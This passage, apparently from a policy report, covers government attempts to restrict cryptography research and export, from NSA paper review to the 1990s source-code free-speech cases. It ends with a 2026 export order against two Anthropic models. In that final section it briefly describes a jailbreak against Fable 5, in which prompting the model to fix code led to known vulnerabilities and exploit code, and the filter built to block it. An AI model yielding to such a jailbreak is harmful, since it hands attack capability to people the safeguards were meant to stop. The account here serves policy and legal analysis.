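The NSA was already trying to influence research through grants. In 1975 a researcher funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American basic science, asked whether only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for such a restriction. After two NSA officials visited in May 1977, a programme officer at the foundation agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but said the foundation would not accept an objection without reasons.

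In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the foundation about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA. The NSA had concluded that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that the two men contact the agency about funding. According to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the dispute reached the front page of the *New York Times* on 27 August.

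The source of funding mattered because the NSA, unlike the National Science Foundation, had officials who could classify the research it funded. Adleman publicly objected to NSA funding.

The foundation approved Adleman's grant in December 1980 with a new requirement that he report any results that might need classification and withhold them for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the same wording. It considered the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after MIT and the foundation agreed on different wording.

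The NSA delayed Rivest's grant by about a year and prompted a review condition on Adleman's, but it prevented neither grant. It also started its own programme of unclassified research grants and made the first award in the 1982 fiscal year.

### The voluntary review scheme of 1981

Inman's dialogue led the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF money. The group's nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered requiring authors to submit all cryptography papers to the NSA, but rejected the idea partly because, without security clearances, they could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed.

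*Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) presented computer scientists with the group's alternative. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. The agency would return the manuscripts promptly and explain, as far as it could, any request to change, cut or delay a paper. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or follow the result.

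The panel partly addressed the concern Bostrom and colleagues raise about one party deciding alone, because the NSA's appointees could not outvote the other members. But the NSA still chose which papers to question, and panel members would have had to rely on it for many of the secret facts.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge directly applicable to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were needed. The scheme never became compulsory. His first objection has held up better, since mathematicians often learn only years later that a result is useful for codebreaking.

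By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, according to Wallerstein. It thought two of them had implications for national security, and everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome of both cases. Wallerstein does not describe what changed in those two papers. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so authors had probably submitted about a third of its output or more, which is a high rate for a scheme with no penalties.

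The low number of objections may mean that very little academic work was dangerous, or that authors who expected trouble did not submit. The NSA worried most about what it called a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that might get through review and do serious damage. Simultaneous submission made such damage more likely, because the journal's referees would already have the manuscript when the agency read it. A voluntary scheme can also work well for years without anyone learning whether it would stop such a paper.

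The voluntary review scheme relied on a small field in which most people knew one another. As companies and foreign universities hired more cryptographers, a growing share of authors had no ties to the NSA and no reason to send it their work. The agency could offer them little in return, since they could have published any paper it approved without the review. The scheme seems to have faded for these reasons, not through a formal decision to end it. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recorded that reviews of academic work had also caused resentment.

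The weakness of simultaneous review became obvious in 1989. Ralph Merkle, a pioneer of public-key encryption, had designed new ciphers at Xerox, and the company sent his paper to the NSA. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But an outside reviewer also had a copy. It reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy activist, who put it on the internet.

Wallerstein left open whether the scheme could work in other fields, but he listed features of cryptography that those fields lacked: only a few dozen researchers, very few troublesome papers, and an agency that used cryptography itself and could judge each paper. AI has far more researchers, and no single agency knows the whole field as well. Fischer and colleagues expected few AI researchers to take part in voluntary screening unless the risks became much more immediate and severe. They also thought the field was too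 large for screening to be practical outside narrow subfields. Research on breaking ciphers with AI is one such subfield, and the NSA understands it, which may be why the agency's reported request in 2026 went to only two companies.

### The order against zero-knowledge identification, 1987

In 1987, the Patent Office repeated its mistake of 1978. Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, had developed a way for people to use zero-knowledge proofs to show who they are. A shop could check a customer's card without learning anything that would let a dishonest cashier imitate it.

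A simplified version needs only a few multiplications. The card uses a public number n, the product of two secret primes, and holds a secret number s. A second public number, v, is the remainder when s² is divided by n. With n = 3,233 and s = 100, v is 301.

1. The card picks a random number r and sends x, the remainder of r². If r is 50, x is 2,500.
2. The shop asks for either r or the remainder of r × s. The card cannot predict which.
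3. If the shop asks for r, it checks that r² gives x. If it asks for the product, the card sends 1,767, and the shop checks that 1,767² and 2,500 × 301 leave the same remainder, 2,444.

A forger can prepare a fake card to answer only one of the two questions, because anyone who could answer both could work out a valid secret. The fake card therefore passes one round half the time and 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. The shop never sees s, because the random r hides it.

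The three men applied for an American patent in 1986 and described the work at conferences and universities. In January 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, ordered them to keep the work secret and to warn Americans who had learned of it. They were not American citizens, they had done the work in Israel, and many foreigners had already heard about it. The office withdrew the order within days of their complaints, reportedly with the NSA's help.

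The agency had good reason to help. The method proves identity but does not hide messages, so it did not hinder eavesdropping, and the order threatened the cooperation that Inman had spent years building. The episode suggests that a secrecy order is poor evidence that research is dangerous, because the Army requested this one for work that the government's own code experts apparently did not think needed it.

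### Whether delay would have served security

The NSA's case for delaying publication was reasonable. Wallerstein reports that officials feared foreign governments would adopt ciphers the agency could not break, or notice weaknesses in the ones they already used. Publication might also reveal something about American codes. Some American machines still in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was designing equipment to last until 2030. Even a few years of delay could therefore have extended the life of old equipment.

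Most of the disputed work explained how to make ciphers, whereas the research that the NSA reportedly asked companies to pause in 2026 was about breaking them. Better ciphers help anyone with something to protect, and officials knew that businesses would need them. The Commerce Department commissioned *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981) to examine how government limits on research and exports would affect private needs for security. Wallerstein warned that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by altering computer data, and that too much secrecy about encryption could weaken the defence against them.

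In the 1990s RSA became the standard protection for card payments on the web. Delaying its publication by a year or two in 1977 would probably have made little difference to shoppers two decades later. A longer delay could have done real harm, because commerce also needed the public research on how to break RSA. In 1977 its inventors published a message encrypted using a 129-digit number, which Rivest estimated would take 40 quadrillion years to factor. About 600 volunteers factored it in eight months, finishing in 1994, using methods that mathematicians had published since 1977. The first web shops were opening around then, and their designers knew they needed longer keys.

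The best evidence in favor of secrecy comes from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted for civilian use in 1977. Its designers at IBM already knew of differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by tracking how small changes in a message alter the encrypted version. They strengthened DES against the attack and, after discussions with the NSA, published nothing about it. Biham and Shamir, working in Israel, rediscovered and published the technique around 1990. It had stayed secret for about 16 years, and during that time DES, the most widely used civilian cipher, remained safe from a practical version of the attack.

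Designers who did not know about differential cryptanalysis could not protect their ciphers against it. In 1987 engineers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published FEAL, a cipher they intended as a faster alternative to DES, but the technique broke it easily.

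## Export rules on encryption code and the free-speech rulings, 1991 to 2000

Joseph Meyer warned in 1977 that a talk on ciphers might break arms export law, and the wording of the rules gave him some support. Through most of the 1990s, those rules were the government's main way of slowing the spread of encryption. They applied more widely than secrecy orders, covering anyone who sent a program abroad or put it on the internet, whether or not they had applied for a patent. Philip Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger each sued, arguing that the rules violated their freedom of speech. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, before any of the cases reached the Supreme Court.

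### How a program became a munition

The United States put ciphers on its list of controlled arms in 1954, when few people outside armies, embassies and spy agencies used strong encryption. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the president decides what belongs on the Munitions List, and exporters of listed items need a State Department licence. By the 1990s the list included tanks, body armour and cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality". That wording covered programs for locking office files as well as military ciphers. Officials defended its breadth by citing, as Inman had, the need to read foreign messages.

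In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated him for illegal export until early 1996, when they closed the case without charges. Later that year the government issued rules making explicit that putting encryption software on a website counted as exporting it, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions to keep people abroad from downloading it. Anyone who wanted to publish an encryption program on a website open to the whole world therefore needed a licence.

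### The Justice Department's warning of 1978

Government lawyers had foreseen the constitutional problem. In May 1978, weeks after the Patent Office silenced George Davida, the Justice Department sent Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, a memorandum on cryptography and the arms export rules. The department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) summarises the memorandum's reasoning. The rules required speakers to get permission before almost any discussion, in America or abroad, in which technical data could reach a foreigner. The lawyers concluded that this was a prior restraint and presumptively unconstitutional.

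They thought two changes might save the licensing system without narrowing it. The State Department would have to define more precisely when it could refuse a licence, and the government would have to seek prompt review by a judge whenever it barred someone from communicating cryptographic information. The revision the department proposed in 1980 did not include the second change.

The 1981 opinion also distinguished between speech that is part of a deal and speech to the public. Edler Industries, an American aerospace firm, had given a French company technical help after the State Department refused it a licence. An appeals court held that the government could prosecute such a firm if the firm had reason to know of a forbidden military use. The Justice Department agreed, comparing the help to information that one bank robber gives another. But it considered it presumptively unconstitutional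 to require a licence from a university lecturer with no link to a foreign enterprise, even if she suspects that someone in the audience will take the data home.

The Justice Department's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) went further on public information. Once information is in the public domain, its lawyers wrote, they could not "conceive of circumstances in which its export could be constitutionally restricted". The State Department exempted public information from its controls on "technical data". But it treated encryption software as a weapon, not as data about one, so in its view the exemption did not apply even to publicly available programs.

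### Karn: the book and the disk

In February 1994 Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. Part of the book prints source code, the human-readable text of a program, for several ciphers. The department replied in less than three weeks that it did not control the book's export. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code. The department classified the disk as a munition and rejected two appeals, the second by letter in June 1995 (State Department, 1995).

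The government argued that the code on the disk, unlike the code in the book, was ready for a computer to use. A computer cannot run source code until a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine executes. The Commerce Department, which later took over the case, said that a user could compile the code on the disk in seconds, while a reader of the book would have to type or scan it first. Karn's side replied that this made no significant difference, although he conceded that the book took more time and effort.

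In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, federal trial judge Richey (1996) ruled for the government. The arms export law barred him from reviewing whether the disk belonged on the list, but he could still consider whether the restriction was constitutional. He assumed, without deciding, that the code was speech. Because the government wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from hiding their messages and did not object to Karn's ideas, he applied the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards. Under that test, a restriction must be within the government's power, further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and limit speech no more than that interest requires.

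Karn objected that the restriction achieved nothing because people abroad could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey called this a disagreement with the president's foreign policy and refused to examine it. This refusal is the weakest part of his ruling, because a court can hardly tell whether a restriction furthers an important interest without asking whether the restriction works.

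Richey's ruling in Karn's case has little weight as precedent. In 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over the export rules, an appeals court returned the case to the trial court without deciding whether Richey was right. Karn's lawyers at Venable (1998) were still arguing the free speech claim there the following year.

### Bernstein: source code and the power to refuse

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The export rules covered encryption software but not hash functions, which turn a message into a short string of fixed length. Snuffle showed how to turn a one-way hash function, whose output can't be worked back to the message, into a cipher. A foreigner with an uncontrolled hash function could therefore easily make controlled software. The Snuffle code filled less than four printed pages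 and could not encrypt anything by itself, because it left out the hash function.

The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to export his academic paper, his source code and a set of instructions in English. It dropped its claim over the paper only after he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), the trial judge, Patel, held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. President Clinton had just moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 Patel struck down the Commerce Department's rules too, partly because they treated encryption more harshly than other software.

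The government appealed, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one. Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, wrote that cryptographers use source code to explain their methods precisely, much as economists use graphs. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which hardly limited them. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the department, which also had no firm deadline, but no court could review the final decision.

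The government mainly argued that it regulated what code does, not the ideas in it. Fletcher answered that even a neutral rule cannot make speech depend on an official's unlimited discretion. She also rejected the argument that speech loses constitutional protection if it has a practical function. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that the government could not then claim the power to license talking. But the ruling was narrow. It did not cover object code, and the government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the nation, the exception judges discussed in the Pentagon Papers case.

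Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought exporting source code was more like conduct than speech, because most people who obtain encryption code want to protect their messages and will never read the code. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules only as they applied to his own work. Nelson was probably right about most users, but Bernstein had submitted extensive evidence that specialists read and discuss such code, and the government had offered none to rebut it.

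The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in Bernstein's favor on 30 September 1999, when it voted to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* before a larger panel (Hug, 1999). The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the trial court dismissed what was left of the suit in 2003. The withdrawn opinion has no force as precedent, and Patel's rulings do not bind other judges, although people still cite *Bernstein* as the case that established that code is speech.

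### Junger: protection without a verdict on the rules

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post short encryption programs on his website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted were subject to export controls. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but he would need a licence to export it electronically if it contained controlled code. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people export such code mainly to transfer a capability, not to communicate.

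The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed that decision in April 2000. Chief Judge Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He compared it to a musical score, which musicians can read but most of the public cannot. Courts consider what the code does only when deciding whether the government has justified the restriction. The government must then show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them. Richey had declined to consider either question in Karn's case.

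Martin did not decide whether the export rules complied with the First Amendment. The Commerce Department had amended them in January, so he sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new version. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and judges elsewhere have cited it. It establishes that the First Amendment protects source code, but not that people have a right to publish any particular program.

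### Why the government relaxed the rules

In the mid-1990s, American companies could generally export encryption only with keys of up to 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student, used a network of ordinary workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. By then the government was letting companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys, a condition it dropped at the end of 1998. In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after a single review. It also let people post publicly available source code without prior approval, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address.

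Commercial pressure against the export controls had been growing for years. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) described a conflict between the needs of American eavesdroppers and those of American businesses, which wanted to protect their data and sell security products abroad. A foreign bank had little reason to buy a deliberately weakened American product if a local firm sold a strong one. By 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls.

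The controls looked increasingly pointless as encryption software became available abroad. In 1997 PGP's publishers printed its source code in a set of books, which they could legally export. Volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages and rebuilt the program. They had to do some tedious work because the rules treated printed and electronic code differently, the distinction on which Karn had lost his case, but the software still left America.

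The lawsuits added to the pressure for looser export rules. A week after Fletcher's opinion, *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), a law firm's note published on FindLaw, predicted that the ruling, if it survived, would force the administration and Congress to revisit encryption policy. The White House announced its plan for looser rules that September, while the opinion still stood. But the lawsuits cannot explain the whole change. All three concerned source code, and the government also loosened the rules on finished retail products, which no appeals court had ordered it to do. Commerce and foreign competition probably mattered more for the products, and the lawsuits for the source code.

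### Rules about ideas and rules about what code does

A law against publishing methods of breaking RSA would restrict mathematics because of what readers could learn from it. Courts call such a law content-based and normally apply strict scrutiny. The government must then prove that the law protects a compelling interest in the least restrictive way, and few laws survive this test. A law against supplying software that unlocks other people's bank accounts targets what the software does. If it restricts speech as a side effect, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which resembles the *O'Brien* test and is much easier for the government to satisfy.

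The government can therefore restrict the publication of code even when a court accepts that code is speech. In *Universal v Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program that unlocked films on DVD. Writing for the court, Judge Newman accepted that the program was speech but found that the order was aimed at its ability to unlock the films.

A licensing system also raises the problem of official discretion, the basis of Fletcher's ruling. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, another 1981 opinion, advised that the government could cover far more conduct by punishing people afterwards than by requiring approval beforehand. An agency worried about AI research would thus have a stronger legal case for prosecuting a company that sold an attack tool to a hostile state than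 for requiring every laboratory to submit its papers.

### From a theorem to model weights

Harold Abelson of MIT, an expert witness for Bernstein, used square roots to show how mathematics turns into code. The square root of 10 is the number that gives 10 when multiplied by itself, but knowing this is not enough to find it. An ancient recipe for finding it is to guess 3, divide 10 by the guess, average the result with the guess, and repeat with that average as the new guess. Two rounds give 3.16228, which is correct to five decimal places. A programmer can write the same recipe in a few lines that a computer can run. A neural network could also learn to estimate square roots from examples, but its weights would be a long list of numbers in which a reader would struggle to find any method.

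A theorem proving that a fast way to break a cipher exists would have the strongest claim to protection. Fletcher had "no doubt" that courts would scrutinise a licensing rule for papers containing equations as a prior restraint, and even the State Department gave up its claim to Bernstein's paper. The government would probably need to meet something close to Justice Stewart's standard to block the theorem's publication.

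Pseudocode, a recipe written in a mixture of ordinary language and mathematical notation, is nearly as safe. It resembles Bernstein's English instructions, which Fletcher considered even closer to the core of free speech than his source code. However, the practical gap between pseudocode and source code has narrowed since 1999, because an AI coding assistant can now often turn pseudocode into a working program within minutes. If ease of conversion were enough to make a text a device, as the government argued about Karn's disk, a clear enough paragraph of English would be a device too. That is a good reason for courts to reject the argument, but if they protect the paragraph, its readers can still get most of the program.

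Under *Junger*, the First Amendment protects runnable source code, but a rule aimed at what the code does would probably face only intermediate scrutiny. Even if the code were a working attack on the encryption that banks use, the government would have to show that stopping its publication would help, which would be difficult if the theorem and pseudocode were already public.

Model weights are the hardest to classify. They resemble the object code that Fletcher declined to consider, because people run them and do not normally read them. A model with 70 billion weights, printed at 1,000 numbers a page, would fill 70 million pages, so exporting it as a printed book, as was done with PGP, is hardly practical. But researchers do study weights to learn how a model works, and they publish altered versions to demonstrate findings. Bernstein won partly because cryptographers testified that they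 used source code to communicate, and a developer would need similar evidence about weights. The developer might well persuade a judge that releasing weights is sometimes expressive. The court would then probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most to a rule based on what the model can do, and the government would have a good chance of winning if it could prove the danger. Present export rules exclude most published work, but an agency can change that exclusion far more easily than a court can abandon a constitutional right.

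### Gun files and chatbot output

The closest later test of these ideas involved files for making guns. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, posted designs for a plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. The State Department told the group to remove the files because posting them might be an unlicensed arms export, the same theory it had used against encryption. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files many thousands of times. Defense Distributed sued in 2015.

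The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, refused in 2016 to suspend the restriction while the case continued. The majority reasoned that files posted during the lawsuit would stay online permanently even if the government won, whereas the group's loss would be temporary if the group won. Judge Warren had reasoned in a similar way about the hydrogen bomb article. The Fifth Circuit majority did not decide whether the files were speech. Judge Edith Jones dissented, arguing that the restriction was a prior restraint and that the majority had failed to take the free speech claim seriously.

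The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish, but several states sued and a judge in Seattle blocked the settlement. Since 2020, Commerce Department rules have controlled the online posting of certain firearm files if a printer or milling machine can use them with little or no further processing. The rules cover a file that makes a machine produce a pistol's frame, but not a written explanation of how the pistol works. This is again the distinction between the book and the disk, though officials have at least drawn it more carefully.

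Judges have only begun to consider whether an AI system's output is speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let a mother's lawsuit against Character Technologies go ahead. The mother blamed the company's chatbot for her teenage son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Conway said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. Her ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts. It also has limited bearing on research, because a mathematician who checks an attack that an AI system found and publishes it under her own name is speaking for herself, whatever the status of the model's words.

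## The export order against two Anthropic models, 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from using two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The department had fought Bernstein and Junger over encryption code in the 1990s. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

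The department lifted the restriction after 18 days, and nobody has reported a court ruling on whether the order was lawful. It applied to finished products, but the rules behind it also cover technical knowledge, including some unpublished research.

### The order and how it ended

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

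More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The European Commission warned that the controls should not discriminate, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

The government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, and customers around the world regained access the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). His use of "approve" is surprising because no American law required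 a company to get approval before releasing a model.

The same day, Anthropic committed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, assign its staff to help the testers, and tell officials about serious failures of its safeguards. It also promised computing power for government research.

### What the two sides said had gone wrong

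The dispute began when the government learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to do something its safeguards should block.

David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser, gave the government's side, saying that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Rozenshtein quotes his claim that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

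Anthropic said that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and said this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, and many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests.

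Anthropic's account is more specific than the officials' account. Anthropic named the models and the tasks, while officials have not published a test showing what Fable 5 could do that other models could not. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a great deal of money at stake. It also said that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing unit, agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. Outsiders could not easily check this because officials had told CAISI that month to stop publishing its assessments.

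The claim that the company refused to withdraw the model has support outside the government. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

Other explanations soon circulated. A single-source report suggested that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. Others suspected retaliation. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. This is some evidence of retaliation, but it also fits Sacks's account, in which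 the other companies had not refused a request.

Hoefer separates two standards that a government might apply. It could restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. The first standard is close to the test of "counterfactual possession" that Shevlane and Dafoe proposed for publications, and Anthropic's defence depends on it. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the second, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. That argument is strong for published weights or papers but weaker for Fable 5, since Anthropic kept the weights on computers it controlled and was able to cut off every user within hours.

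### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main authority over exports of dual-use items. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. They cover goods, software and "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

The department usually adds a control by publishing a rule. Sending an is-informed letter is faster, because the department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about sales to specific Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic instead covered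 every foreign national in the world, which Just Security called unprecedented.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited, and neither applies straightforwardly.

The first, a regulation about military intelligence, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the order also barred people who aren't military-intelligence users, such as a dentist in Denmark. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The department could argue that only a general ban would work in practice, because Anthropic couldn't tell the dentist from a Russian officer, but this wouldn't establish that the regulation permits such a ban.

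The second provision, in the 2018 Act, allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Congress gave the example of informing a person that a licence is required, so the letter is a recognised method. But the Act applies this power to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. If officials skipped that process for Fable 5, the provision gives them much less support.

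Few companies would test such doubts by ignoring a letter, because wilfully breaking the export rules can lead to up to 20 years in prison. Congress also exempted most decisions under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to challenge an agency in court. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but judges usually accept the second argument only if the violation is clear.

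### Whether using a model is an export

Under US export law, a company can export technology by sending it abroad or by releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The second is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled blueprints to a Canadian engineer in Seattle counts as an export to Canada. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not considered foreign persons.

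The dispute over Fable 5 is about what a user receives. If a customer in Toronto asks the model to factor 3,233, the customer receives the answer, 61 and 53, but the model's weights stay on a server. Harvard Law Review argues that this is not a release of the model. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology itself, and that potential access is not enough. It had also long advised that selling computing power over a network was a service outside the rules, because the seller sends the customer no software or technology.

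The rules on ordinary software support the same conclusion. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the version a machine runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source from it. If giving a foreigner in Seattle a complete program in object code is not an export, it is hard to see why letting him send questions to a running program should be.

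The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. A distiller can produce a fair imitation without seeing the weights, so one could argue that enough answers release the technology. But this would justify limits on bulk use more readily than a ban on a single question, and the bureau's position on potential access weighs against treating every user as a distiller.

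Rozenshtein also raises the theory that a model's answer may be controlled technology. If Fable 5 gave a foreign customer the information needed to build a controlled cyberattack tool, that answer would plausibly be an export. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models and did not single out any kind of answer. To defend the whole ban on this theory, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

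The department's case is strongest for the weights, because giving a foreign employee direct access to them probably is a release of technology. But that part of the order may have done the least for security. Rozenshtein points out that it could lock out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses that had built the models into their own products might also have to stop foreign staff from sending requests to a controlled model, even through automated tools.

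The Biden administration had tried to control weights through an ordinary published rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list and exempted weights that a developer had published. In May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the control on weights stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule on chips formally removed it, but many commentators, including Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay, treated the rule as rescinded from May 2025 or even earlier. The department still had a listed control on model weights in June 2026 but did not cite it, perhaps because it had promised not to enforce the rule.

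The same November rule restricts what owners of advanced American chips abroad may do with them, including renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier asked Congress for power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The House passed a bill to grant it in January 2026, but the bill has not become law, and the bureau acted without it. A court might accept the chip rule and still reject the Fable 5 order, because the chips, unlike the model, at least crossed a border.

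Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and its product depended on the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It employed developers in Canada, so it would have had trouble even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. It argued that no existing export category covered access to a model hosted in the cloud. The government restored the service a week after Legion sued, which gave the government a good argument that the judge had nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that the department might do the same thing again.

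### When the rules cover a research paper

A mathematical paper can legally count as technology. The control list already includes tools for defeating encryption and the information required to develop them. An unpublished, practical method of factoring RSA-2048 would plausibly qualify, so sending it to some countries could require a licence even without a letter. It would be much harder to argue that a theorem with no practical use, like Anthropic's lattice result, is information required to build anything.

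Most research needs no licence because the regulations exclude published information. Information counts as published once anyone interested can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, a journal, an open conference or a public website. The exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to foreign co-authors, editors or referees, provided that the author intends to make it public if they accept it.

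The exclusion doesn't cover a result that has only been presented at an invitation-only workshop or shared under a promise of secrecy. It also doesn't cover classified information, even after a leak. Special rules apply to some encryption software and to gun files that a 3D printer can use directly.

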